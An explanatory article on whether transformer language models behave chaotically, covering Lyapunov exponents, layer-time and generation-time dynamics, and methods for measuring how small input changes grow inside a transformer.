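# Chaos and sensitivity to small input changes in transformer language models

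## What would it mean for a language model to be chaotic?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces its output one piece at a time, adding each new piece to the input for the next. In mathematics, chaos is a behaviour of some systems that follow fixed rules with no randomness, in which two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different futures. Edward Lorenz described it in 1963 in a simple model of the weather, and it is one reason weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range.

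Chaos theory is relevant to transformers because a transformer works in steps, and a small difference at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, claim to find "hallmark signatures of chaos" in a small reasoning model. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats chaos as one of fifteen concepts that carry over from the study of pendulums and oscillators, and explains where the analogy is weak. Judging such claims requires knowing which process inside the model they concern and what conditions a process must meet to be chaotic in the mathematical sense.

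### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Each layer then updates the vector for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, weights that sum to one, and then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, with matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function between them. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received and do not replace it, so a running sum passes up through the network. This running sum is the residual stream.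 If x(ℓ) stands for the vectors of all tokens after ℓ layers, and f(ℓ) for everything the next layer computes, then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(ℓ)[x(ℓ)].

Most current models apply a normalization step before each block. This step divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, so the block receives an input of standard length no matter how long the residual stream vector has grown.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampled decoding divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draws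 on the token with the highest logit, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. The model then adds the new token to the end of the context, which is the text so far, and runs all its layers again.

### What chaos requires

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one. If each state has exactly one successor, the system is deterministic. As the rule repeats, many systems settle toward a set of states called an attractor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes four kinds of attractor. The first three are a fixed point, a loop with a fixed period, and a regular pattern with no fixed period (its example is the tides). The fourth, to which chaos belongs, is an intricate set on which the state wanders and never seems to repeat.

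The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the usual measure of how fast neighbouring states separate. If two states start a tiny distance d apart, their distance after n steps is roughly d·e^(λn), where λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth factor per step. The states separate exponentially when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. A system with many dimensions has several exponents, because a difference may grow in one direction and shrink in another, and the largest is the one that matters for chaos.

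An average of this kind doesn't show how much the growth varies from step to step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an error changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The error ends 32 times larger, a geometric average of 2 per step, even though it shrank on the third step. The logarithm of that average, ln 2, is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the same rate taken over a limited number of steps.

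Chaos has no generally accepted definition. Scientists mostly look for a positive Lyapunov exponent, while mathematicians often prefer Robert Devaney's definition, which is based on how orbits fill the space. Both have known counterexamples. For judging a neural network, it is enough to call a system chaotic if it applies a deterministic rule repeatedly, its state stays within bounds, nearby states separate exponentially on average, and the state does not settle into a fixed point or a cycle. Without any one of these conditions, the definition would include systems that nobody wants to call chaotic.

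The encyclopedia uses the map x → 1.1x as a counterexample to one well-known definition of chaos. Starting from 0.5, the values grow without limit and never repeat. Any difference between two starting values grows by 10% at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.1, about 0.095, which is positive. But nothing complicated happens, since both sequences go to infinity and the ratio between them stays constant. A chaotic system must stretch differences while folding the states back into the same region, and folding requires nonlinearity.

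Neighbouring orbits can also separate too slowly for a system to count as chaotic. *Defining Chaos* (Hunt and Ott, 2015) discusses a map of two angles in which the first angle advances by a constant amount at each step and the second advances by the current value of the first. Every orbit eventually passes close to every point of the space, and neighbouring orbits drift apart by the same amount at each step. After a thousand steps, an error in the first angle has produced an error about a thousand times as large in the second. Exponential growth of even 10% per step would have multiplied it by more than 10⁴¹. Hunt and Ott class the map as non-chaotic because such slow drift makes prediction comparatively little harder.

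### A worked example

The map x → 4x(1 − x), on the numbers from 0 to 1, meets every condition. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219 and so on, and it never leaves the interval. Substituting x = sin²θ shows why it is chaotic. Then 4x(1 − x) becomes 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ. This doubles any small difference between two angles, and the squared sine folds the result back into the interval. So for almost every starting point, the exponent is ln 2, about 0.693.

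A difference of 10⁻¹⁰ then doubles, on average, at every step. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 × 10⁹, the difference reaches order one after about 33 steps. It can't grow further because the interval is only one unit long, and from then on knowing one sequence doesn't help predict the other. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about ten steps.

The finite-time exponents for this map are much less steady than the long-run exponent. The slope at x is 4(1 − 2x), so starting from x = 0.2, a tiny difference grows by a factor of 2.4 on the first step and only 1.12 on the second. The finite-time exponent is 0.88 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.73 after five.

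Even here, a positive exponent is not enough to establish chaos. A state that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, yet the slope at that point is −2, so the exponent is again ln 2. Hunt and Ott make the same objection in general, noting that a fixed point that repels nearby states has a positive exponent but that it would be absurd to call it chaotic.

Other systems behave chaotically for a while and then stop, which is called transient chaos. Hunt and Ott give a simple example, a map that stretches the segment from 0 to 1/3 threefold and the segment from 1/2 to 1 twofold, so that each covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Points that land in the gap between the two segments leave the interval, and almost every point ends up at a fixed point at −1/2. One sixth of the remaining points leave at each step, so about 16 per cent remain after ten steps and about 0.4 per cent after thirty.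 A point that stays in the interval for five steps would show every sign of chaos over that time, but after a hundred steps practically all the points would be at or near the fixed point.

By comparison, if each layer of a 32-layer network enlarges a small difference by a factor of 1.1, the total growth is 1.1³², or about 21. The network is sensitive to small differences, which may well affect what the model writes. But a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ grows only to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and would need about 240 layers to reach order one. The first 32 steps of x → 1.1x produce exactly the same growth, and that map is not chaotic. A larger factor would not be enough to show that the network is chaotic either. A factor of 2 at every layer would match the average growth of the chaotic map above, but the long-run exponent describes growth as the number of steps increases without limit, and the network stops at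 32. The Stanford encyclopedia warns against tests that infer chaos from some form of exponential growth in noisy data, since one can fit an exponential to any growth in uncertainty.

### Layer time, generation time and feedback loops

Farid describes three processes in a language model, each with its own measure of time: the passage through the layers, the training of the weights, and the generation of text. Training is a dynamical system with its own literature, but the weights are fixed while a model answers a prompt. The question of whether a small change to the input grows therefore concerns only the passage through the layers and the generation of text.

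In layer time, each layer is one step. The state is the residual stream for all tokens, which consists of continuous numbers, so differences between states can be arbitrarily small. The rule that updates the state is deterministic. Jaca and colleagues call one token's path through the layers a vertical trajectory. This path is short, since models have between 6 and about 100 layers by Farid's count, and the rule changes at each step because each layer has its own weights. As a result, only finite-time versions of attractors and exponents apply.

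Different weights in each layer would not by themselves rule out chaos, because Hunt and Ott's definition covers systems whose rule changes from step to step, including systems under random or chaotic outside influence. Their measure, expansion entropy, is the exponential rate at which the steps expand small volumes inside a chosen region, minus the rate at which trajectories leave that region. A positive value means chaos. But this measure is also a limit over infinitely many steps, and an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. If all layers shared one set of weights, an experimenter could run the block for longer, but with separate weights there is no layer to run after the last. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it makes sense to ask whether it is chaotic in the long run, treating layers as time steps.

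An ordinary transformer may still be a steep function, but steepness alone doesn't make a function chaotic. For example, multiplying an input by 1,000 once turns a difference of 0.001 into a difference of 1, without any chaos. We can still ask how steep the forward pass is, in which directions and for which inputs. The growth of the residual stream complicates the answer. If the vectors grow 10% longer at each layer, a difference between them that also grows by 10% stays the same size relative to them.

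In generation time, each generated token is a step. Jaca and colleagues describe a horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token's hidden state at a fixed layer from one generated token to the next. This process can run for thousands of steps, so the shortage of steps is less severe, but the state is harder to define. Farid defines it as the whole context, which grows with each token, so the process never returns to an earlier state. A model that keeps repeating a phrase is then in a cycle only with respect to its recent tokens. Jaca and colleagues instead use a fixed-length window that drops its oldest hidden state as it adds the newest. This gives a bounded space of constant dimension, which is much closer to the textbook setting, though it describes a real run only once the window is full.

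Greedy decoding from a fixed window cannot be chaotic in the strict sense, because a deterministic rule on a finite set of states must eventually repeat itself. This is a weak objection to calling language models chaotic, since it would also rule out chaos in a computer that iterates 4x(1 − x), which has finitely many states too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of 1,000 tokens can hold about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts, so many that a run need never return to its starting text.

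A more serious problem is that no two texts are a tiny distance apart, since the smallest possible change to a text is one token. To define an exponent, an experimenter has to perturb the continuous numbers that represent the text, as Jaca and colleagues do by adding small random vectors to the prompt's embeddings. The perturbed numbers then determine which token is chosen, and this choice changes abruptly at a threshold. If the two leading logits are 7.001 and 7.000, raising the second by 0.002 reverses their order, and the text continues with a different token. This can happen without any exponential growth, just as a thermostat switches on when the temperature crosses a set point, so a single flip is not evidence of chaos. Jaca and colleagues report that their trajectories mostly separate in jumps, when the chosen token changes, and that smooth exponential curves fit the data poorly. Farid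 writes that the generation-time exponent "has not been measured for language models".

A model can amplify small disturbances in layer time but not in generation time, or the reverse, so a result for one does not carry over to the other. The layers might enlarge a disturbance a hundredfold, but the text would stay the same if the most likely token remained well ahead of the others at every step. Or the layers might shrink every disturbance but leave enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts with and without the disturbance would diverge.

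Two runs of a language model on the same prompt at a temperature above zero will usually give different answers, because the random draws differ. Hunt and Ott distinguish this effect from chaos by giving both trajectories the same random inputs and checking whether they still separate. In their example, a point on a circle moves at each step by a random amount plus K times the sine of its position. Its path looks erratic for any value of K, but the expansion entropy is zero for K between 0 and 1 and appears from their numerical experiments to become positive only above 1. The equivalent test for a language model is to run two slightly different inputs with the same sequence of random numbers, or to avoid random draws by using greedy decoding, as Jaca and colleagues did.

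Researchers also study a third process, the soft-token map, in which the model's next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. Because the loop involves no random draw or threshold, it is a continuous map with a derivative at every step, and, as Farid points out, the standard tools of chaos theory apply to it. Of the processes discussed here, it is the closest to what mathematicians mean by a system that could be chaotic, but evidence of chaos in it would not necessarily apply to a model that writes text. Unlike the soft-token map, such a model chooses a token at each step. This choice discards any small difference that doesn't change which token is chosen, except for traces in the stored hidden states of earlier tokens, and turns a difference that does change the choice into a different token.

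## How is sensitivity to small changes measured inside a transformer?

Researchers can estimate how fast a small difference grows by running a model twice from slightly different states and measuring the distance between the runs. They can also compute derivatives, which give the effect of an infinitely small change without a second run. Both methods yield a Lyapunov exponent when the process has enough steps. When it has too few, or when choosing a token makes the distance jump, researchers use descriptions of the whole trajectory instead. These descriptions are easier to compute, but processes that are not chaotic can produce similar results.

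### Perturbing and rescaling

In the map x → 4x(1 − x), a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ stops growing after about 33 steps, when it is as large as the interval itself. An experimenter who let two copies run for 1,000 steps and divided the logarithm of the total growth by 1,000 would get about 0.023, although the exponent is 0.693. The standard remedy is to shrink the difference back to its original length at regular intervals:

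1. Run the system for a while and discard these steps, so that the state settles.
2. Draw a random vector, scale it to a small length k, and add it to the current state x. The result is a second copy, y.
3. Run both copies for τ steps.
4. Measure the new distance d between the copies and record ln(d/k).
5. Rescale the difference y − x to length k without changing its direction, and add it to the current x to get a new y.
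6. Return to step 3, and repeat for M rounds.

If d₁, …, d_M are the distances at the end of each round, the estimate of the largest exponent is

λ ≈ [ln(d₁/k) + … + ln(d_M/k)] / (Mτ).

The direction of the difference has to stay the same in step 5 because a random vector is a mixture of directions that grow at different rates. The fastest-growing part outgrows the others in every round, so after some rounds the difference points almost entirely along it. Using a new random vector in each round would lose this alignment and usually make the estimate too low.

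The division by τ matters because each recorded logarithm covers τ steps. *Transient Chaos in BERT* (Inoue, Ohara and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to ALBERT, a language model that uses one shared layer repeatedly. The paper's printed version of the algorithm records ln(d/k) over 10 steps in one analysis and 50 in another, without dividing by the number of steps. A system that doubled every small difference at every step would therefore get a value of 6.93 in the first analysis and 34.7 in the second, although its exponent is 0.693 in both. The undivided value still has the right sign and can be used to compare two models with the same τ. But the division is necessary for comparing the value with one from another study, or for predicting how soon a difference will reach a given size.

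In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) applied the algorithm to the soft-token map. He set k to 10⁻⁶, rescaled after every step, discarded the first 300 steps and measured the exponent over the next 300. He called a run chaotic only if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and its final state did not closely match any of the previous 32 states.

Even 300 steps can be too few to distinguish chaos from a long transient. Jones drew 192 settings labelled chaotic from each of two large scans and ran them for 100,000 steps. In that time, 176 settings in one sample and 143 in the other did not settle into a cycle. The rest were long transients, which ended after 600 to 97,500 steps. A chaotic label from a short run therefore means only that the system behaved chaotically during that run.

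### Using derivatives instead of a second run

The Jacobian J of a function is the matrix of its derivatives. If the input changes by a small vector v, the output changes by approximately Jv. Jaca and colleagues studied a model whose hidden states have 1,536 entries, so the Jacobian of one of its feed-forward blocks for a single token has 1,536 × 1,536, or about 2.4 million, entries. They computed this matrix exactly. Attention mixes tokens, so its Jacobian includes the derivatives of every token's output with respect to every token's input. For 1,000 tokens, it would have about 2.4 trillion entries and take up 4.7 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

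The software that trains neural networks can multiply this matrix by a vector without storing the matrix. A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, carries v forward through the computation alongside the ordinary values and applies the chain rule at each operation. A vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, is computed backwards from the output, as gradients are during training. Power iteration uses both products to estimate the spectral norm. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, computes u = Jv and then w = Jᵀu, rescales w to length 1, and uses the result as the next v.

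This works because every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …, called its singular values. Each round of power iteration multiplies the part of v along each direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part along the most-stretched direction soon outweighs the rest, and the length of Jv approaches σ₁, which is the spectral norm. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds. If σ₂ is 90 per cent of σ₁, that shrinks the part along the second direction, relative to the part along the first, by a factor of almost 40,000. If σ₂ is 99 per cent of σ₁, more than a third of that relative part remains. The estimated norm is then only slightly wrong, because the matrix stretches both directions by nearly the same amount, but it is always too low. Farid found a worse case in measurements of training, where several of the largest singular values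 were close together and changed order at every step.

The spectral norm describes the worst case, in which the change points in the most sensitive direction:

‖J‖₂ = the largest value of ‖Jv‖ over all v of length 1 = σ₁.

For a change in a random direction, the corresponding formula is

average of ‖Jv‖² = ‖J‖_F² / D = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_D²) / D,

where D is the number of input dimensions and ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. Jaca and colleagues report this second quantity as the average stretching factor, but it is a squared factor. A value of 4 means that lengths roughly double.

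The average can also be unrepresentative of a typical change. Take a matrix with 100 dimensions that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other 99 tenfold. Its spectral norm is 10, and its average squared growth is (100 + 0.99)/100, or about 1.01. About two thirds of randomly chosen vectors get shorter, even though a value above 1 is usually read as expansion on average. Nearly all of the average comes from the few vectors that lie close to the expanding direction. A Lyapunov exponent averages logarithms, so it depends much less on such rare large values.

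Jacobian-vector products also allow perturb-and-rescale without a second copy. The experimenter runs the model once while tracking a vector v. At each step, they multiply v by that step's Jacobian, record the logarithm of its growth and rescale it. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with 32 perpendicular vectors at once, for a transformer that repeats a block of layers. All 32 would otherwise turn toward the fastest-growing direction, so QR decomposition makes them perpendicular again after each repeat and gives the growth of each one.

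That study also had to leave out one direction of change, which is adding the same constant to every entry of a token's vector. This has no effect on the blocks, because the model's normalization step subtracts the mean. But the residual stream carries the constant forward unchanged, so the difference is multiplied by exactly 1 per repeat, which gives an exponent of zero, the logarithm of 1. If this direction were included, the largest exponent would be zero even if every other difference shrank, and the model would wrongly appear to be on the border of instability.

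A negative exponent applies only to very small differences. To test larger ones, *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* rotates each token's vector by a chosen angle and then lets the model continue. Rotations of 0.6 or 1.0 radians (about 34 or 57 degrees) eventually changed some of the bits the model produced.

### Growth in each layer and growth overall

Multiplying the spectral norms of individual layers can greatly overestimate how much the layers together amplify a small change. For example, suppose one layer is the matrix diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer is diag(0.5, 2), which does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But together the layers return every vector unchanged, so the norm of the pair is 1. In a stack of 32 such alternating layers, the product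 of the norms is about 4.3 billion, while the true growth factor is still 1.

Averaging over random directions does not solve the problem. Each of the two matrices has an average squared growth of (4 + 0.25)/2, or 2.125, and the product of the two averages is about 4.5, but applying both matrices in sequence leaves all lengths unchanged. The combined growth depends on whether the second layer stretches the same directions as the first, which cannot be determined by measuring either layer alone.

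The product of the norms is still useful as an upper limit. The combined growth can never exceed it, so norms below 1 at every layer would prove that all small differences shrink. Norms above 1 leave the question open. The correct finite-time exponent for K layers comes from the product of their Jacobians:

Λ = (1/K) · ln σ₁(J_K … J₂J₁).

Power iteration can compute this too, by passing vectors forward and backward through the whole stack.

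Farid compared the two calculations in Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints from training, by dividing the logarithm of the whole stack's norm by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' norms. The ratio would be 1 if each layer's most-stretched direction lined up with the direction that the next layer stretches most, and it is 0 for the two diagonal matrices. After training, it was 0.36 in a 6-layer model and 0.22 in a 12-layer model. These figures come from eight prompts of 16 tokens each, but they show that the problem also occurs in real models. For individual layers, Farid also subtracted the logarithm of the residual stream's growth, so that a difference that grows at the same rate as the stream scores zero.

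The same error arises with successive steps of a feedback loop. In one scan of the soft-token map, Jones averaged the logarithms of the single-step norms. The median was 2.98 per step for chaotic runs and 2.57 for periodic ones, which would mean that small differences grow about 20-fold and 13-fold at every step. The median exponent of the chaotic runs was only 0.30, or growth by a factor of 1.35 per step. The single-step norms therefore greatly overestimated the growth, and they differed little between chaotic and periodic runs.

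Multiplying several consecutive Jacobians before taking the norm improves the estimate. Jones tested this on 24 runs. In the chaotic runs, the estimate's median excess over the true exponent fell from 2.72 per step for single steps to 0.32 for blocks of 8 steps and 0.036 for one block of 32. With blocks of up to four steps, the estimate had the same sign as the exponent in 13 of the 24 runs, little better than chance. With blocks of 16 steps, the signs matched in 22 runs.

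### Choosing the size of the change

Any method that uses two actual runs needs a perturbation of some definite size. If it is too large, the model's response is no longer proportional to it, and if it is too small, rounding error swamps it. A common way of estimating a derivative is the central difference,

[F(x + hu) − F(x − hu)] / 2h,

where u is a direction of length 1 and h is the step size. The error from the curvature of F is proportional to h², so a step ten times smaller makes that error a hundred times smaller. But the computer also rounds each value of F by some roughly fixed amount, and dividing by 2h turns this into an error proportional to 1/h.

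Jones measured the error in finite-difference derivatives of the soft-token map, using 64-bit numbers (about 16 significant digits). As the step size h shrank, the error fell with the square of h until h was about 3 × 10⁻⁶, then grew in proportion to 1/h. The best relative accuracy was a few parts in a billion. Derivatives computed with the chain rule have no step size, and two independent ways of calculating them agreed with each other more than ten thousand times as closely. This accuracy is a good reason to prefer Jacobian-vector products, which use the chain rule, wherever the software allows them.

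The best step size, which balances the two errors, depends heavily on the number format. If a function and its derivatives are all of order one, the best step is roughly the cube root of the relative rounding error. That is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 64-bit numbers, close to what Jones found, and about 0.08 for a common 16-bit format with a rounding error of about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A step that large may well be outside the range in which the change in the model's output is proportional to the change in its input.

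Rounding can create a positive exponent where none exists. If each copy carries random errors of relative size s, the copies will be about √2·s apart after each step, even if the model shrinks every difference. Resetting the difference to length k before each step then gives a false growth rate of ln(√2·s/k). With s = 10⁻⁷ and k = 10⁻⁶, this is −1.96, too low to matter in most cases. With k = 10⁻⁸, it is +2.65, which makes a stable system look strongly chaotic. Repeating the measurement with a different k shows whether an exponent is false, because the false rate rises by 1 whenever k shrinks by a factor of e, while a real exponent stays the same. Jones proposes this test as a rule of thumb and used it to explain false exponents in some of his early runs. His two-copy exponents also agreed to within 0.0041 with ones from Jacobian-vector products at 448 settings.

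Jaca and colleagues had a narrower range of usable perturbation sizes, because they worked with 16-bit numbers and generated text. The perturbation had to be large enough to stand out from rounding error but small enough not to change the first generated token, so they chose lengths between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. To check this choice, they varied the perturbation and measured its size in the middle layers. The response scaled as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exponent of 1 would mean it was exactly proportional. For still smaller perturbations, the response stopped shrinking and stayed at the level of the rounding error. The check supports their choice for a single pass through the layers, but it doesn't show that the response stays proportional over hundreds of generated tokens.

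### Measures taken on whole trajectories

Because the distance between two runs that generate text tends to jump, researchers also compare or describe entire sequences of hidden states. The usual distance between two hidden states x and y is the cosine distance,

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It ignores their lengths, which suits models that normalize their vectors anyway. For a small angle θ in radians it is approximately θ²/2, so if the angle grows at a rate λ, the cosine distance grows at 2λ. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to cosine distances directly. A rate obtained in this way has to be halved before anyone compares it with an ordinary exponent.

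A single changed token is enough to produce a large cosine distance, because the two runs then process different words. Averaging the hidden states over a window of tokens can make this jump look like gradual growth. With a 16-token window, the distance keeps climbing for 16 tokens after a sudden change. To control for token choice, an experimenter can force both copies to use the same tokens. If the runs still separate, the separation comes from the hidden states themselves; otherwise, it came from the choice of tokens. Any distance curve must flatten out at the distance between two unrelated texts.

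The first-divergence time is the number of tokens that two runs generate before they first differ, so measuring it doesn't require choosing a distance. Jaca and colleagues treat it as an inverse measure of chaos. But a disturbance can flip a near-tie between two logits without growing. If a constant disturbance is large enough to flip one token in a hundred, the runs will differ after about 100 tokens on average.

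An experimenter can tell these cases apart by repeating the test with a perturbation 1,000 times smaller. If the disturbance is constant, near-ties close enough to flip become 1,000 times rarer, and the average wait rises from 100 tokens to about 100,000. If the disturbance increases by the same amount at each token, the wait becomes about 32 times as long. If it grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the wait increases by only about 69 tokens. The test requires a wide range of usable perturbations, but the range that Jaca and colleagues used spans only a factor of two, so the test would need higher-precision numbers.

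A recurrence plot describes a single trajectory, with no perturbation. It is a square grid with time along both axes and a dot at position (i, j) if the states at times i and j are closer than some threshold. A cycle produces long unbroken diagonal lines, because if two states match, so do the states that follow them. White noise produces isolated dots. In a chaotic system such as Lorenz's weather model, the diagonals are short because two stretches of the trajectory stay close for a while and then diverge. Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of the grid, 3 or 5 per cent, has dots. This makes different trajectories comparable, but it also guarantees dots for any trajectory, even pure noise, so only their arrangement is informative.

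Short diagonals can also appear without chaos. Any text that reuses a four-token phrase is likely to produce one, and so is a cycle disturbed by noise. Farid calculated the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines for an oscillator that is periodic when undisturbed. The median share was 0.97 without noise, 0.48 with moderate noise and 0.42 with strong noise. For text generated by GPT-2 with random sampling, the median was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6; the model tends to repeat itself at the lowest of these temperatures. Intermediate values therefore occur in systems whose irregularity comes from random numbers.

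The correlation dimension measures how many directions a trajectory occupies. The Grassberger–Procaccia method estimates it by measuring how the share of pairs of states closer than a distance ε falls as ε shrinks. Halving ε halves the share if the states lie along a line (dimension 1) and reduces it to a quarter if they fill a surface (dimension 2). The share is generally proportional to ε^D, where D is the dimension, and D is often not a whole number for chaotic attractors.

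A low dimension does not prove that a deterministic rule produced the trajectory, because the path of a random walk through a space of many dimensions has dimension 2. A high dimension is hard to measure. A trajectory of 3,000 tokens, about the most that fits in the context window used by Jaca and colleagues, has about 4.5 million pairs of states. If the dimension were 20, halving ε would leave about one pair in a million, or about four pairs, which is too few to show a trend. States that are close in time also tend to be close in space, which lowers the estimate, so researchers usually leave such pairs out of the count.

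The general way to rule out these explanations is to repeat the analysis on surrogate data, artificial sequences that share some properties of the original but lack the one in question. For a recurrence plot, the simplest surrogate is the same set of hidden states in shuffled order. If the diagonals remain after shuffling, the dynamics did not produce them, but their disappearance shows only that word order matters, which is true of any text. Shuffling doesn't change the set of distances between states, so it can test the correlation dimension only if the count leaves out pairs that are close in time. Noise with the same correlations over time as the original is a stricter test of both measures. Human-written text passed through the same model would be stricter still. It has the grammar and repetition of ordinary language, but the model did not choose its words, so any feature it shares with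 generated text can't be evidence of chaos in generation.

Jaca and colleagues compared their correlation dimensions with those of random vectors and of text generated by random sampling. They reported no comparison with shuffled or surrogate trajectories. Random vectors are a weak test because almost any language has more structure than they do. Sampled text is a more informative comparison, but sampling also makes a model repeat itself less, and fewer repetitions would change the count of close pairs even if neither text were chaotic.

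### The measures side by side

| Measure | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter records | What can be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and rescale | The state, by a vector of length k | Logarithm of the growth in each round, divided by τ | The largest exponent, if the run is long and the result does not depend on k; chaos only if the state also stays bounded and does not settle into a cycle |
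| Jacobian-vector products along a run | Nothing; the change is infinitely small | Logarithm of the growth at each step | The same, without a step size; nothing about large changes |
| Spectral norm of one layer | Nothing; worst direction | Largest singular value | An upper limit on growth in that layer; no conclusion about the whole stack if it exceeds 1 |
| Average over random directions | Nothing; random direction | Mean squared growth | Average growth in one layer, possibly due to a few directions |
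| Spectral norm of the whole stack | Nothing; worst direction | Largest singular value of the product of Jacobians | How steep the forward pass is for one input; not whether it is chaotic |
| Cosine distance | The embeddings of the prompt | Angle between hidden states at each token | When two runs separate; growth of the disturbance only while their tokens agree |
| First-divergence time | The embeddings of the prompt | Number of tokens before the texts differ | How easily the text changes; the type of growth only if the size of the change varies widely |
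| Recurrence plot | Nothing | Pairs of times with similar states | Where a trajectory repeats itself and for how long; chaos only if surrogates look different and an exponent supports it |
| Correlation dimension | Nothing | Share of close pairs at each distance | Roughly how many directions the states occupy; not whether a deterministic rule produced them |

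## Which parts of a transformer enlarge a small difference, and which shrink it?

Researchers first answered this question for networks with random weights, where a short calculation gives the average growth of a small difference per layer. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the calculation is no longer exact. For a trained transformer, researchers have to differentiate each block separately.

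### Order and chaos in random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied a plain deep network with no attention, normalization or residual stream. Each layer has N neurons, and neuron i receives the input

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ) + bᵢ,

where the hⱼ are the inputs to the previous layer's neurons and φ is a function such as tanh, which is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The weights Wᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases bᵢ are random numbers with variance σ_b². The growth of a small difference u then follows in four steps:

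1. Changing hⱼ by uⱼ changes φ(hⱼ) by φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of φ.
2. Neuron i in the next layer therefore changes by Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ. The bias is the same for both inputs and drops out.
3. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean square of this change is (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)²uⱼ².
4. Summing over all N neurons removes the 1/N. If u points in a random direction, its squared length has grown by the factor

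χ = σ_w² × the average of φ′(h)².

χ multiplies the squared length of a small difference at each layer, so the length itself grows by a factor of √χ, and the corresponding exponent is ½ ln χ. Suppose σ_w² is 4, half the neurons have a slope of about 1, and half are on the flat parts of tanh. Then χ is 2, and each layer makes a small difference about 41 per cent longer. Larger weights also push more neurons onto the flat parts, which lowers the average slope, but Poole and colleagues found that the direct effect of the weights is stronger. With the biases held fixed, χ therefore rises with σ_w and eventually passes 1.

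When χ is below 1, any two inputs become more alike at every layer and end up perfectly correlated. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, in which nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1, typically after about 20 layers. The separation stops there because tanh keeps every neuron's activity between −1 and 1. The researchers call this behaviour transient chaos because it ends at the network's last layer. Unlike in the earlier use of the term, the network doesn't settle into anything.

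The formula for χ is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a layer of finite width, the growth factor varies randomly, which reduces typical growth even when the average factor is 1. For example, multiplying a difference by 1.1 and then by 0.9 leaves 0.99 of it. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) therefore places the boundary at a somewhat larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory does. Earlier work had left this point in dispute.

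### What sensitivity adds to a random network

Enlarging small differences lets a deep network compute complicated functions. Poole and colleagues showed this by feeding in all the points of a circle and following the resulting curve through the layers. The curve's length grows by a factor of √χ per layer, so with χ = 2 it is about 1,000 times longer after 20 layers. Enlarging a circle normally flattens it in proportion, but in the chaotic phase the bends in tanh add new curvature at every layer, so the curve gets longer without flattening out. The total amount of turning along the curve therefore grows exponentially with depth.

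A single hidden layer cannot do the same. Poole and colleagues proved that when a layer of N tanh neurons maps a circle to a curve, the curve's length, scaled for the number of neurons, is at most 2√N. They also used a weighted sum of the network's outputs to fit a random function of position on the circle. Deeper random networks fitted it more closely, but widening a one-layer network to 10,000 neurons did not reduce the error in the finest details.

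These results show that a sensitive network can give very different outputs for similar inputs, but not that training can find useful weights for it. Too much sensitivity is a disadvantage in training.

### Why training works best near the boundary

Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, the derivative of the model's error with respect to that weight. It calculates gradients backwards from the last layer. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that in a random network the mean square of the gradients changes by the same factor χ at each layer. With χ = 0.95, the squared gradient at the first of 240 layers is about 200,000 times smaller than at the last, so the early layers barely learn. With χ = 1.05, it is about 120,000 times larger, and a training step small enough for the first layer would hardly change the last. The researchers measured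 exponential growth and decay of this kind in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons.

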